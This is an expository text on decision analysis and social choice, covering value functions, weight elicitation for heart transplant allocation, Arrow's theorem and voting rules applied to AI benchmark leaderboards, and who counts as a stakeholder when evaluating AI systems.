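Each v is a curve showing what different amounts of one effect are worth. In *Measurable Multiattribute Value Functions* (Dyer and Smith, 2022), Smith asks whether mutual preferential independence is enough for additivity. Dyer agrees but raises the case in which analysts define each attribute's curve independently. The theorem guarantees that suitable curves exist, but if analysts draw one curve for waiting and another for urgent cases without comparing the two effects, their curves may not be suitable.

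Gambles require a further condition, utility independence, which means that someone's preferences between gambles on one attribute don't depend on the fixed levels of the others. If each of two attributes is utility independent of the other, Keeney's theorem allows only one kind of departure from simple addition:

u = k₁u₁ + k₂u₂ + (1 − k₁ − k₂)u₁u₂.

Here every utility runs from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), and k₁ is the utility when the first attribute is at its best and the second is at its worst. If k₁ and k₂ sum to 1, the last term disappears and the function is additive. Otherwise, the function is called multiplicative.

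Suppose the director rates the best detection with the worst staffing at 0.4, and the reverse also at 0.4. The remaining 0.2 comes only from having both, which makes sense if a flagged emergency helps the patient only when a nurse is free to respond. She is then offered two coin tosses. In the first, she gets the best of both or the worst of both. In the second, she gets the best detection with the worst staffing, or the reverse. An additive function would give the two tosses equal values, because each offers an even chance of the best detection and an even chance of the best staffing. Her function gives 0.5 for the first and 0.4 for the second. Anyone who prefers one toss to the other doesn't have additive utilities.

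Keeney considers the additive and multiplicative forms the practical choices once there are four or more attributes. He thinks these forms may be a good approximation even when the conditions for them don't hold exactly. That is plausible for the hospital's three systems, which differ modestly, but assuming it is riskier for a system that would halve the nursing staff.

### Limits, priorities and missing exchange rates

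Constant weights also imply that the twelfth minute saved is worth as much as the first. With the weights of 1, 3 and 1 that the hospital used to compare baselines, A scored 16 and C scored 15. But suppose the nurses have no use for more than two spare minutes per patient. A's four staff minutes then count as two, and its score falls to 14, below C's. The curves in the additive function can represent such diminishing returns, provided that someone asks where they begin.

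A hospital might instead set a minimum, such as one additional urgent case per 10,000 patients. That rules out A, and the nurse's next choice is C, which she values at 9. She might do better by running A on half the days and B on the other half. On average, this would catch 1.5 additional cases per 10,000 patients and save 2.5 staff minutes per patient, which she values at 1.5 + 10 = 11.5. This plan meets the minimum if it applies to the average, but not if it applies to every day. Whoever sets a minimum should also be ready to reject an otherwise excellent system that narrowly misses it, such as one that catches 0.99 additional cases.

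A patient who refuses any extra risk of a missed emergency would rank the systems by urgent cases first and use waiting time only to break ties. This is a lexicographic ordering. Taken literally, it puts B above a system that catches 2.99 additional cases and saves every patient an hour. Since measured effects almost never tie exactly, the other columns would rarely affect the ranking.

Such an ordering is more workable when the categories are broad, as in the current American rules for allocating donated hearts to adults. According to Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, these rules use 68 tiers, defined by a patient's medical status, blood match and distance from the donor. Within a tier, waiting time decides who comes first. No length of wait moves a patient ahead of someone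 in a higher tier, but waiting time still matters because many patients share a tier.

The director may also find that she has no exchange rate to report. Suppose she can't rank A against B, and then A's vendor finds a way to save one more minute. If A and B had been exactly equal to her, the extra minute would now make A better. If she still can't rank them, they weren't equal, and any single weight would misdescribe her preferences. She can still rule out some weights. If she is sure that an urgent case is worth between 2.5 and 6 minutes of waiting, and she ignores staff time, A loses at every rate in that range. B and C remain unranked, which accurately describes her preferences but doesn't tell her which one to buy.

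### A leaderboard for each user

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky applied this kind of reasoning to language technology leaderboards. Others had already criticised leaderboards, but Ethayarajh and Jurafsky describe their critique as the first to use a framework of utility. They treat a leaderboard as a consumer of models so that they can compare its ranking with the preferences of practitioners, the people who use models.

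The leaderboard's "utility" depends only on rank. If the best model is 92% accurate and the next is 85% accurate, raising the second model's accuracy to 91% makes it better for anyone who uses it but leaves it in second place. A practitioner's utility rises with any gain in accuracy. It also depends on what the model costs to run, how fast it answers and how robust it is, such as to unfamiliar text. As a multi-attribute value function, a typical leaderboard gives cost and robustness a weight of zero.

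Ranking models by accuracy alone affects what developers build. In one of Ethayarajh and Jurafsky's examples, two simple models score 78% and 81% on a task and a large one scores 92%. A light model with about 85% accuracy might suit many people, but the leaderboard gives developers no reason to make one. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky concede that developers still build some light models because there is practical demand for them. DistilBERT, for example, is 40% smaller and 60% faster than the model it imitates and keeps 97% of its language understanding.

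Practitioners want different things, so no single ranking can satisfy them all. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky therefore propose that leaderboards require developers to report figures such as model size, energy efficiency and response time. A website could then let each user re-rank the models by her own weights and filter out any that are too large for her. Groups with a common goal, such as programmers of multiplayer games who need fast responses, might be able to share one set of weights.

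In 2020, leaderboards had adopted only parts of this approach. SNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, listed model sizes but didn't use them in its ranking. SuperGLUE, a collection of language tasks, considered accuracy on a test for gender bias, and a few competitions capped memory use or required entrants to report it.

A page with adjustable weights would be an improvement, but it could reproduce the problem with system D. If the site rescales each column between its worst and best models, adding one very slow model can change a visitor's ranking even though her settings stay the same. It would be safer to ask her how much accuracy she would give up to get an answer one second sooner.

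### Finding the weights

A few trade-off questions can narrow a weight down quickly. An interviewer asks the patient whether she would wait eight more minutes so that staff catch one more urgent case per 10,000 patients. She says no to eight minutes but yes to four, so her exchange rate is between four and eight minutes per extra case. For this purchase the interviewer can stop there, because B is best for her at any rate above three.

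For his doctoral research, Keeney interviewed the nurse who ordered blood for a hospital in Cambridge, Massachusetts. If she ordered too little, doctors would ask for blood that wasn't in stock, and if she ordered too much, some of it would pass the legal limit of 21 days. Her answers met the independence conditions, and the resulting utility function seemed to represent her preferences reasonably well. She had a liberal arts degree and no scientific training, and Keeney came to suspect that a willingness to think hard about consequences matters more for this task than a quantitative education.

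Willingness to pay uses money as the common unit. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky suggest asking practitioners how much they would pay to cut a model's response time from 200 to 100 milliseconds with everything else unchanged. The answers let each buyer compare speed with accuracy, but they don't reliably show who needs the improvement more. A student may offer less than a bank because she has less money, even if the delay bothers her more.

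Analysts can also infer weights from what people choose. If a hospital bought C after considering only waiting and urgent cases, its choice suggests that it valued a caught case at between two and three minutes per patient. This method avoids hypothetical questions, but the purchaser may have misunderstood the figures, or A may have been out of stock. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky note that people may choose a model with incomplete information and that usage statistics are rarely public. A hospital's purchases reflect the preferences of whoever signs the contract, which may differ from its patients' preferences.

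### Weights for allocating donated hearts

Zilberstein and colleagues used trade-off questions to find out what people want from the American system for allocating donated hearts. They asked people to compare the overall results of two hypothetical allocation systems. Other researchers have asked which of two patients should come first. Zilberstein and colleagues object that this confuses means with ends, since a respondent can have firm views about individual patients without knowing how many lives a rule based on those views would save.

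To develop the current American rules for allocating donor lungs, the network that runs the transplant system showed participants pairs of attributes, such as blood type and distance, and asked which was more important, all else being equal. As the network describes it, the question didn't specify an amount of either attribute, so it is open to the same objection as a direct rating of importance.

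As an example of the alternative, the new study asked a respondent to compare options A and B. Recipients gained 0.7 more years of life on average under B than under A, and among patients still waiting for a heart, the share who survived a year rose from 53.5% to 67.4%. But patients from disadvantaged areas had a 57.2% chance of getting a transplant under B, compared with 62.6% under A. The respondent also saw three other differences. The study translated most of the figures into numbers of people or deaths a year, and the respondent could answer A, B or "too close to call".

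A computer program started with every possible set of six weights that sum to 1. Each answer eliminated some of them, because a respondent who prefers B must have weights that give B at least as high a total. The program chose its next question to cut through the middle of what remained, and after up to 30 questions it could switch to a slower method with a guaranteed limit on the expected number of questions. People needed about 40 questions on average. The average weights of the 26 people who finished were:

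| Result of the allocation system | Range | Average weight | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life gained per donated heart | 5–22 | 0.37 | 0.17 |
| One-year survival without a transplant | 50–100% | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| Transplant within a year of joining the list | 40–100% | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| Transplant rate, disadvantaged areas | 20–80% | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Transplant rate, patients who are biologically hard to match | 20–80% | 0.10 | 0.16 |
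| Miles travelled per heart | 0–1,000 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

Dividing each weight by its range shows how much one unit of each effect is worth. A year of life per heart is worth 0.37 ÷ 17, or about 0.022, and a percentage point of survival on the waiting list is worth 0.28 ÷ 50, or 0.0056. The average respondent would therefore give up one year of life per heart for about four percentage points of survival. With these weights, B scores about 0.08 higher than A in the comparison above, mostly because more patients survive the wait.

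The standard deviations are large, especially for hard-to-match patients, so some respondents cared about these patients far more than the average suggests. Zilberstein and colleagues took the mean because it maximises the sum of the respondents' utilities once everyone's weights are on a common scale. This reasoning assumes that people's utilities should be summed, which is a separate question.

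To check the weights, the researchers asked each person ten more questions. The fitted function predicted 75.8% of the answers exactly, and 91.2% when the researchers allowed errors of up to 0.1 in the difference between two options. The function is linear, so it can't represent thresholds or diminishing returns. They chose that form partly because the number of questions needed to find the best outcome under arbitrary preferences can grow exponentially with the number of effects. They also tested whether language models could predict answers better by reading people's written explanations. For the 13 people who had written any, the linear function got 82.3% right and the best language model 79.2%. The difference is four answers in 130, so it is weak evidence that people trade off effects at constant rates.

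Zilberstein and colleagues then trained an allocation policy to maximise the average respondent's function and tested it in a simulation based on records from April to December 2019. An ideal policy with perfect foresight scored 0.466. The trained policy scored 0.441 and the current rules 0.308, which the study reports as 95% and 66% of the ideal. But utilities have no natural zero, so those percentages depend on where each scale starts. If the survival scale began at 80% instead of 50%, with each percentage point worth the same as before, every score would fall by 0.168 and the current rules would reach 47% of the ideal.

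Comparing differences avoids this problem. The trained policy closes about 84% of the gap between the current rules and the ideal. A simpler policy, which gives each heart to the patient with the most years of life to gain and ignores the other five results, scores 0.430 and closes 77%. The weights on those five results therefore add little to the total, though they matter to some patients. In disadvantaged areas, 66.2% of patients get a transplant under the trained policy and 60.8% under the simpler one.

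These scores can't reveal a mistake in the weights, because the policy was trained and scored with the same function. It also matters whose weights they are. The respondents came from academic communities, more than half had doctorates, and another 22 people quit before finishing. Zilberstein and colleagues report the respondents' ages, education, ethnicity and region, but not whether any of them had ever needed a heart transplant. The study is good evidence that ordinary trade-off questions can produce usable weights in a reasonable time, but finding out what patients on the waiting list want would require a different sample.

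### One score or a profile

The triage patient's value function shows why Mondal and Bhardwaj are wary of a single total. It gives B a score of 19. Because her weight for staff time is zero, the score would still be 19 if B added an hour of nurses' work per patient, and anyone who saw only the score would not know about the extra work.

Yet they accept that deciding to deploy a system ultimately requires an ordering, and leaving the weights unstated doesn't remove the trade-off. If the director compares waiting and urgent cases and picks A, she has treated a caught emergency as worth no more than two minutes per patient, or about 333 hours of waiting in total. She can defend that figure, or reject it and change her mind, only if someone works it out.

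Unstated weights can also waste lives or time. Suppose one department declines to catch an additional emergency because it would add 400 hours of waiting, while another accepts 1,200 hours to catch one. If both reversed their decisions, the hospital would catch the same number of emergencies with 800 fewer hours of waiting. Nobody will notice this unless the departments compare how many hours of waiting each accepts to catch one more emergency.

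The best practice is to publish the score with the separate effects, the weights, and the points at which changing the weights would change which system scores highest. A nurse who distrusts the patient's weights can then replace them with her own. The hospital could also skip the weights and choose the system that ranks first on the most effects, but this ignores how large the differences are.

Keeney recommends building value functions even when nobody has a decision to make, because they help people isolate where their judgments and preferences differ. One study in his survey built utility functions for 89 clinicians and for 30 parents of children with a cleft lip or palate, covering speech, hearing, appearance and the cost of treatment. The clinicians and parents wanted much the same things. If they had disagreed, the functions could have shown whether they differed over hearing or over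 cost.

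## Ranking AI systems when the metrics disagree

The publisher of a leaderboard can't ask every reader how much accuracy they would give up for a faster answer. Some benchmarks therefore avoid choosing weights for the metrics. Instead, they rank the models on each metric and combine the rankings with a voting rule, treating each metric as a voter. Social choice theory, the study of such rules, shows that the combined result can be incoherent even when each individual ranking makes sense.

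### A cycle among three models

Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, found a simple case in HELM MMLU. MMLU is a collection of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, and HELM, an evaluation project at Stanford, records how long models take and how much text they produce as well as how often they are right. Three models had these results in formal logic:

| Model | Accuracy | Time (seconds) | Length of output (bytes) |
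|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.65 | 0.49 | 1.17 |
| Qwen1.5 | 0.49 | 0.32 | 2.00 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 1.00 |

The models are compared on accuracy, time and length, and lower is better for time and length. Under pairwise majority, one model beats another if it is ahead on more of the metrics. GPT-4 is ahead of Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length, Qwen1.5 is ahead of GPT-3.5 on accuracy and time, and GPT-3.5 is ahead of GPT-4 on time and length. Every model loses to one of the others, so no ranking of the three agrees with all the majorities.

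This is a Condorcet cycle, named after the French mathematician who described the problem in 1785. It has the same shape as the preferences of the stamp collector in the money pump, but here each separate ranking is transitive, and the cycle appears only when someone combines them. (The models date from 2023 and early 2024, and newer ones have long since replaced them, so the numbers are useful as an illustration and not as buying advice.)

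Gordienko and colleagues found at least one cycle in 51 of the 57 subjects. This figure makes cycles seem more common than they are, because a single cycle anywhere was enough for a subject to count, and the researchers checked 1,540 possible trios of the 22 models under 20 combinations of three metrics. They also tested 83 smaller sets of three to nine models. When the metrics were accuracy, time and length, majority voting gave a consistent ranking in 80.8% of cases. Someone ranking a whole leaderboard will therefore probably run into a cycle, although comparisons of a handful of models usually avoid one.

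### Arrow's theorem

A different voting rule could avoid the cycle, but it would have some other defect. Kenneth Arrow proved this in 1950. Suppose there are at least three models and at least two metrics, and the rule uses only the rankings. Then no rule can meet all of these conditions:

- Universal domain: the rule gives a result for every possible combination of rankings.
- Social ordering: the result is a complete and transitive ranking.
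- Weak Pareto: a model that is ahead of another on every metric is ahead of it overall.
- Non-dictatorship: there is no single metric whose order always becomes the overall order, whatever the other metrics show.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the overall order of two models depends only on which of them is ahead on each metric, and not on how any third model does.

The formal logic results can show why these conditions clash. Suppose a rule meets all of them except perhaps non-dictatorship, and that accuracy and time together always outweigh length. Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on both accuracy and time, so the rule must rank it higher overall. If the rule ranks GPT-4 level with or above Qwen1.5, then by transitivity GPT-4 also ranks above GPT-3.5. Accuracy is the only metric on which GPT-4 beats GPT-3.5, so accuracy alone has outweighed time and length. If the rule ranks GPT-4 below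 Qwen1.5, time alone has outweighed accuracy and length, because time is the only metric on which Qwen1.5 beats GPT-4.

In either case, one metric has decided the order of two models against the other two metrics. By independence, it will do so again whenever each metric puts those two models in the same order as before, wherever the third model ranks. A further step in the proof extends this to every pair of models, which makes the metric a dictator. If accuracy and time together can't outweigh length, a similar argument makes length the dictator. With more metrics, the proof keeps dividing a winning group of metrics into smaller ones until only one metric is left.

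Every voting rule therefore violates at least one condition. Pairwise majority doesn't always produce an ordering, and ranking models by accuracy alone makes accuracy a dictator. The rules most common in benchmarks violate independence.

### Counting places

The Borda count gives a model points for its place on each metric. With n models, first place earns n − 1 points, second place n − 2, and last place none. When no models tie on a metric, the Borda count produces the same ranking as the mean win rate, a common benchmark score for how often a model beats a randomly chosen rival.

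In formal logic, each of the three models comes first once, second once and last once, so they all get 3 points. Now add a hypothetical fourth model that is the least accurate, produces the longest output, and is slower than Qwen1.5 but faster than the other two. Qwen1.5 beats the new model on every metric, so nobody would choose it. But each old model gains a point for every metric on which it beats the new one. Qwen1.5 gains 3 points and wins with 6, while GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 gain 2 each and finish with 5. The developers of Qwen1.5 could also win by entering a slightly worse copy of their own model.

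Gordienko and colleagues found real cases in which adding a model to a ranking reversed the order of models already in it. In high-school world history, they ranked 15 of the most accurate models by their average place on accuracy, time and length, then added a version of Llama-2 that was less accurate than all of them. Claude-3-Opus dropped from third place to fifth, behind Qwen1.5 and GPT-3.5. Llama-2 was faster than Claude-3-Opus but slower than GPT-3.5, so it pushed only Claude-3-Opus down a place on time. In 44 of the 57 subjects, adding one model reversed the order of at least one pair of the original 15.

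Partly because of this problem, HELM's team replaced the mean win rate with the mean score on a newer leaderboard. Xu, Mai and Liang (2025), in *HELM Capabilities*, explain that the win rate depends on which models are compared and that tiny differences in scores can reverse ranks. By mean score, Gemini 2.0 Flash led Claude 3.7 Sonnet by 0.679 to 0.674, mainly because of its high score on competition mathematics.

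Adding a model can't change the order of the others under a mean score, but taking a mean reintroduces weights between the metrics. The conversation test on this leaderboard uses a scale from 1 to 10, which Xu and colleagues convert to a scale from 0 to 1. One point on the original scale therefore counts as much as 11 percentage points of accuracy on graduate-level science questions. This weighting depends on the length of the scale rather than on readers' preferences.

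### Rankings that fit together

*Beyond Arrow* explores another way out, giving up universal domain. Real metrics don't produce every possible combination of rankings, and for some patterns majority voting never produces a cycle. The best-known such pattern is single-peakedness, which the economist Duncan Black described in 1948. Rankings are single-peaked if some ordering of the models along a line gives each metric one best point, with models doing worse on that metric the further they are from it in either direction. If the line runs from small models to large ones, speed might be best at the small end and accuracy near the large end.

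The results for a subject called human aging have this pattern:

| Model | Accuracy | Time (seconds) | Length of output (bytes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-1106 | 85.7% | 0.472 | 1.027 |
| GPT-4-0613 | 83.4% | 0.406 | 1.000 |
| GPT-3.5 | 76.2% | 0.380 | 1.013 |

In this order, the model that scores best on accuracy is at the top, the best on length is in the middle, and the best on time is at the bottom. The middle model, GPT-4-0613, beats the model above it on time and length, and the model below it on accuracy and length. By the same reasoning, with any odd number of metrics, the model at the median of the metrics' best points beats every other model on a majority of metrics. Removing that model and repeating the argument gives second place, then third, and so on, so there can't be a cycle.

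For formal logic, the three models can't be placed on such a line. The model in the middle could not be the worst on any metric, but on formal logic each of the three is the worst on at least one.

Gordienko and colleagues tested two more patterns. Rankings are group-separable if any set of models splits into two groups, one of which is entirely above or entirely below the other on each metric. The remaining pattern is near-agreement, in which any two metrics disagree about at most one pair of models. The researchers combined their 83 sets of models with 42 sets of metrics. Single-peakedness held in all 57 subjects for 40.9% of the combinations, and at least one of the three patterns did so for 46.5%. With three metrics at a time, the results for individual subjects were:

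| Metrics | Single-peaked | Majority ranking consistent |
|---|---|---|
| Three of accuracy | 99.98% | 100% |
| Two of accuracy, one of efficiency | 82.39% | 99.94% |
| One of accuracy, two of efficiency | 39.79% | 80.84% |

The accuracy metrics all check whether the model's answer matches the correct one and differ only in how much extra text or odd formatting they allow. The pattern is therefore most reliable when the metrics hardly disagree. It was also rare outside HELM. Gordienko and colleagues ranked seven older kinds of classifier by accuracy and two running times on 80 datasets from OpenML, a collection of machine-learning tests. None of the datasets was single-peaked, though majority voting still gave a full ranking on 40 and a single winner on another 21.

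When no model beats all the others, one recommendation is to shortlist the smallest group in which every member beats every model outside it. The user then chooses from the shortlist according to her priorities, such as accuracy. In formal logic, the shortlist contains all three models, so she has to choose among them based on her priorities alone.

A consistent ranking can still be a bad one. On human aging questions, pairwise majority voting ranks GPT-3.5 above GPT-4-1106, even though GPT-4-1106 is about nine percentage points more accurate. GPT-3.5 wins because it is 0.09 seconds faster and its average output is about a hundredth of a byte shorter. Hardly anyone choosing a model would accept that trade, but majority voting ignores the size of each difference.

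### Diversity, stability and other voting rules

Benchmark designers usually want varied tasks, because a model that is good at arithmetic may be poor at conversation. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, argue that this variety makes rankings less stable. They treated each task as a voter ranking the models and measured how much the tasks' rankings disagreed. For 11 benchmarks that use win rates, they took the top fifth of the models and searched for weaker models that would most change the order of these top models when added. On more than half of the benchmarks, at least one top model moved by at least half the length of the list.

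Zhang and Hardt also examined seven benchmarks that average scores. They replaced some of the correct answers to a task with random labels, which should not change how the models rank on that task. The overall ranking changed anyway, and it could change more when the tasks disagreed more. The correlation between disagreement and this instability was 0.96, compared with 0.61 for the win-rate benchmarks.

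The result for averages is less surprising than it looks, because random labels shrink every gap between models on a task by the same proportion, which affects an average in the same way as giving the task less weight. The experiment therefore shows that weights matter mainly when tasks rank the models differently. The size of the effect is more useful to know. Even when the noise could cut a task's weight by at most nine-tenths, the model that moved furthest shifted by between 18% and 71% of the length of the leaderboard, depending on the benchmark. An algorithm searched for these worst cases, and ordinary changes in weight would usually move models less.

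The choice of voting rule matters too. *Vote'n'Rank* (Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2022) offers eight rules for ranking systems on benchmarks and applies several to GLUE, an older collection of language tasks. All of the rules applied ranked the same system first, but the human baseline placed up to 13 places higher than under the mean. On the harder SuperGLUE, three of five voting rules ranked a different system first than the mean did.

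Rofin and colleagues also added systems to GLUE one at a time and counted how often a new system reversed the order of two existing ones. This never happened with the mean, but it happened about eight times per run with the Borda count and fewer than three times with the Copeland rule, which scores each system by the number of systems it beats by majority minus the number that beat it.

The Borda count makes it harder for developers to cheat by training on a benchmark's tasks. In *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026) asked how many tasks a developer would have to train a model on to take first place, assuming that training on a task makes the model the best at it. On BIG-Bench Hard, with 24 tasks and 4,507 models, the median was 22 tasks under the mean win rate, which is equivalent to the Borda count, 13 under the mean score and 12 under pairwise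 majority. On MMLU, which has 57 subjects, the median was 44.5 under the mean win rate and 16 under the mean score.

This is probably because, in an average, a perfect score on one task can make up for poor scores on several others. Under the win rate, first place on a task is worth little more than the high places the honest leader already has. But the study covers only one way to cheat. A developer who enters extra models, like the imaginary copy of Qwen1.5, can exploit the win rate but not a mean.

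*Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* (2026) treats each question in a test as a voter. If every model gets one attempt per question, the Borda and Copeland voting rules rank the models in the same order as accuracy does. Copeland compares models in pairs, and a model wins a pair exactly when the questions only it got right outnumber those only its rival got right. The remaining questions count equally for both, so the winner also has more correct answers in total.

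Another option is to let the rule return probabilities. In *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023), Marc Lanctot and colleagues recommend maximal lotteries, which assign probabilities to the models so that no rival would beat the lottery on average in pairwise votes. For the cycle in formal logic, each model gets a probability of one third. According to *Deviation Ratings* (2025), this was the first method shown both to satisfy independence of irrelevant alternatives and to be unaffected by copies of a candidate. Equal probabilities are a fair description of a three-way tie, but they are little help to a user who can run only one model and cares much more about right answers than about bytes.

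### Whether metrics should have votes

Arrow's conditions are easiest to defend when the voters are people. Non-dictatorship prevents a rule from always following one person's preferences regardless of everyone else's. Metrics have no preferences, so ranking systems by one metric alone isn't unfair to the others. If a patient cares only about missed emergencies, the best ranking of triage systems for her is always determined by that metric, whatever the waiting times are.

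Equal votes are also hard to justify. Berriaud and Wattenhofer (2025), in *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces*, point out that benchmarks, unlike elections, have no inherent need to treat every voter equally. In the invented hospital's single-peaked table, majority voting ranks A first, C second and B last. Suppose the hospital adds separate columns for missed heart attacks and missed strokes, and the systems rank in the same order on both as on urgent cases. B then beats A by three columns to two, although the software hasn't changed.

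To prevent this, Berriaud and Wattenhofer would make similar tasks share their weight, so that adding a near-copy of a task has little effect on tasks unlike it. The designer must supply a measure of how similar any two tasks are. Sharing weight would reduce double counting, but a metric that doesn't matter could still keep a large share because it is unlike the others. For example, length in bytes is quite different from accuracy and time, so it could keep a large share even for readers who don't care about it.

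Arrow's theorem also assumes that the rule uses only rankings. This assumption is natural when the rankings come from different people, because there is no obvious unit for comparing one person's gain with another's loss. But a single stakeholder who knows how much of one metric she would trade for another can compare gains and losses across metrics, so she doesn't need to combine the metrics by vote.

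Suppose a student wants help with formal logic and doesn't mind how long the output is. GPT-4 is 16 percentage points more accurate than Qwen1.5 and takes 0.17 seconds longer, so it is better for her unless she values saving a tenth of a second more than about 9.4 percentage points of accuracy. GPT-3.5 is less accurate and slower than Qwen1.5, so it can't be her first choice however she weighs accuracy against speed. She can rank all three models, and adding a fourth won't change their order.

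Her method avoids Arrow's result because it uses the size of the gaps between scores. If GPT-4's accuracy fell to 0.50, it would still rank first on accuracy, but she might switch to Qwen1.5. Arrow's independence condition would forbid that switch, since the order of the two models on each metric would be the same.

Voting is more useful when the exchange rates between metrics are unknown or a metric has no meaningful units, as with a rating of how easy a model is to interpret. Rofin and colleagues defend rankings because they let an evaluator combine performance with computing cost without putting both on one scale. An evaluator who doesn't yet know what she would trade can reasonably use a majority vote to get a shortlist. She should then check how large the differences are, or she may give up nine points of accuracy for a hundredth of a byte.

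The theorem matters much more when several people have to share one model. Suppose the student cares only about accuracy, a game developer only about speed, and someone with an expensive data connection only about the length of the output. Their rankings of the three models match those in the formal logic table, so a majority vote produces the same cycle. The student could ignore output length when she was choosing for herself, but a shared choice has to take into account the person who pays for it.

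## Who counts as a stakeholder

The invented hospital also has to make one choice for many people. With the weights the patient and the nurse gave, B is best if only patients count, and A is best if only nurses do. Before combining their preferences, someone has to decide whether both groups count, and whether to add taxpayers, the vendors' employees or the residents of the next town. A person has standing in an evaluation if her preferences or welfare count in it. The term comes from law, where it means the right to bring a case to court.

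### Three decisions for designers

Some researchers propose that AI systems should act on the combined ethical views of society rather than on views their designers pick. *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, 2020) argues that designers would still have to make ethical decisions, because society has no single combined view. The result depends on whose views the system includes (standing), how it finds out what they are (measurement) and how it combines them (aggregation).

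Designers can't leave these decisions to the AI system either. To find out whom society wants to include, the system would have to decide whom to consult and how, so it would need initial answers to the same questions. Baum compares this to voting on who gets to vote. In the United States and elsewhere, women gained the vote when men voted to give it to them.

How a self-driving car should drive depends on whose preferences count. A fast car suits the people inside it, while an efficient one is better for almost everyone else, and Baum cites a finding that programming alone can change a car's energy efficiency per mile by 13%. If cars learn how to drive from their occupants, nobody else has standing. The result also depends on how the occupants' preferences are measured. An environmentalist who drives fast will teach her car to speed if it learns by watching her, but to save energy if it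 learns by asking her.

Baum concludes that this weakens the case for following society's views and strengthens the case for choosing an ethical view in advance. The first claim is more convincing than the second. As Baum acknowledges, a designer who tells a system to maximise welfare must also decide whose welfare to include, so the difficulty doesn't favour either approach. The history of women's suffrage also suggests that a badly chosen starting group can correct itself, although the people it leaves out may wait a long time.

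For Baum, having standing means having one's ethical views included, but a person's welfare can also count. Newborn babies have no ethical views, yet it would be absurd to evaluate incubators without considering their welfare. Several disputes about standing become easier once we separate having a say from having one's welfare counted.

### Criteria for standing

The best-known definition of a stakeholder, from R. Edward Freeman's *Strategic Management* (1984), is any group or individual who "can affect or is affected by" the achievement of an organisation's objectives. For triage software, this includes patients, nurses and a hacker who could shut the software down. A manager should plan for the hacker, but his ability to do damage is no reason to count a benefit to him in the software's favour. An evaluator therefore needs only the "is affected by" half of the definition.

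*Toward a Theory of Stakeholder Identification and Salience*, a 1997 paper by Ronald Mitchell, Bradley Agle and Donna Wood, proposes that managers give priority to stakeholders who seem to have power over the organisation, a legitimate claim on it and an urgent need for a response. A large insurer that threatens to end its contract over billing errors has all three. A patient with chest pain has a legitimate and urgent claim but little power, so she depends on someone more powerful to advocate for her.

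This plausibly describes whom managers listen to. But as a rule about who should count, it would give people less weight because they are powerless, so borrowers rejected by a bank's AI model would count for less than the bank's shareholders.

The all-affected principle gives a say to everyone whose interests a decision affects, whether or not the decision-maker has power over them. A narrower rival, the all-subjected principle, gives a say only to people who are subject to the decision, as citizens are subject to a law. *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* (Baum, 2024) cites women's suffrage as an example of the narrower principle and connects the broader one with proposals for democracy across national borders. The two principles can easily lead to different results for AI systems. If a chatbot falsely says that a woman committed a crime, its answer affects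 her a great deal, even though she isn't subject to the chatbot's rules and may never have used it.

Cost-benefit analysts count people without asking them to vote, by adding up what they would pay for their gains and what they would accept for their losses. Analysts usually count only people within one country, and the choice of boundary can largely determine the result. Under President Obama, the American government estimated the cost of emitting a tonne of carbon dioxide by counting damage worldwide. In 2017 the Trump administration counted only damage inside the United States, and at the same discount rate the estimate fell to about a seventh of what it had been. Most of the people who were no longer counted lived abroad and had no vote on the change.

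### The boundary problem

Under the all-affected principle, everyone affected by a decision should take part in it, but often nobody can tell who is affected until the decision has been made. Suppose a hospital is considering software that would send patients with minor injuries to a clinic in the next town. That town's residents will wait longer only if the hospital adopts the software, so whether they are affected depends on the decision itself.

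A city's residents vote on whether to adopt software that would also affect a town, but the town's residents have no vote. If the city rejects the software, the town is unaffected, so it was right to leave the town out. If the city adopts it, the town should have been included. So whether the right people voted depends on the result, which itself depends on who voted. Political theorists use the term "boundary problem" for the difficulty of choosing which group should decide.

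In a 2007 article on the all-affected principle, Robert Goodin replies that we should include everyone whom any possible outcome could affect. This removes the circularity, because the town could be affected and so gets a vote whatever the result. But the agenda could have included almost any proposal, so Goodin accepts that his reading would give virtually everyone a vote on virtually everything.

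The all-subjected principle gives a smaller group, but it may leave out the town's residents because the hospital has no authority over them. The broader principle was attractive because it includes people in their position, whose waiting room fills up because of a decision they didn't consent to.

Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey suggest in *Democracy and Proportionality* (2010) that people should have influence in proportion to their stake in a decision. Suppose the software would save each of the city's 10,000 residents two minutes a year and take 15 minutes a year from each of the town's 2,000 residents. With equal votes, the city wins 10,000 to 2,000. With votes weighted by the minutes at stake, the town wins 30,000 to 20,000. Adding a million people elsewhere with nothing at stake would not change the weighted result, because their votes would have no weight.

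A sharp boundary then matters less, but it still can when many people each have a tiny stake. If those million people would each save three seconds, their combined weight would be 50,000 and the software would win. Someone would have to decide whether three seconds is enough to count. Someone also has to measure the stakes, and the town's residents would have an incentive to exaggerate theirs. In the example, weighted voting picks the option that saves more minutes in total, so it assumes a minute matters equally to everyone.

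Proportional influence is still the best of these replies for an AI system, since such systems often affect a few people severely and many slightly. Someone has to decide first who belongs to the group, but a mistake at its edge matters less under this rule, provided that not too many people have slight stakes.

### Non-users, future people and animals

Most studies of whether a product helps people survey its users. But a product can also affect people who don't use it. Self-driving cars, for example, can kill pedestrians. Who is affected is a factual question, which an evaluator has to answer for each system by tracing the effects of its use. Whether everyone affected should also have a say in judging the system is a separate question. An evaluator could reasonably count every pedestrian's safety but consult only a sample of pedestrians, or an organisation that represents them.

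About a quarter of the world's people were under 15 when Baum wrote, and he thinks that denying children a say might not matter hugely, because parents care a great deal about their children's future. He worries more about people who will be born long after today's voters have died. These people could vastly outnumber those alive today, and nobody can survey them.

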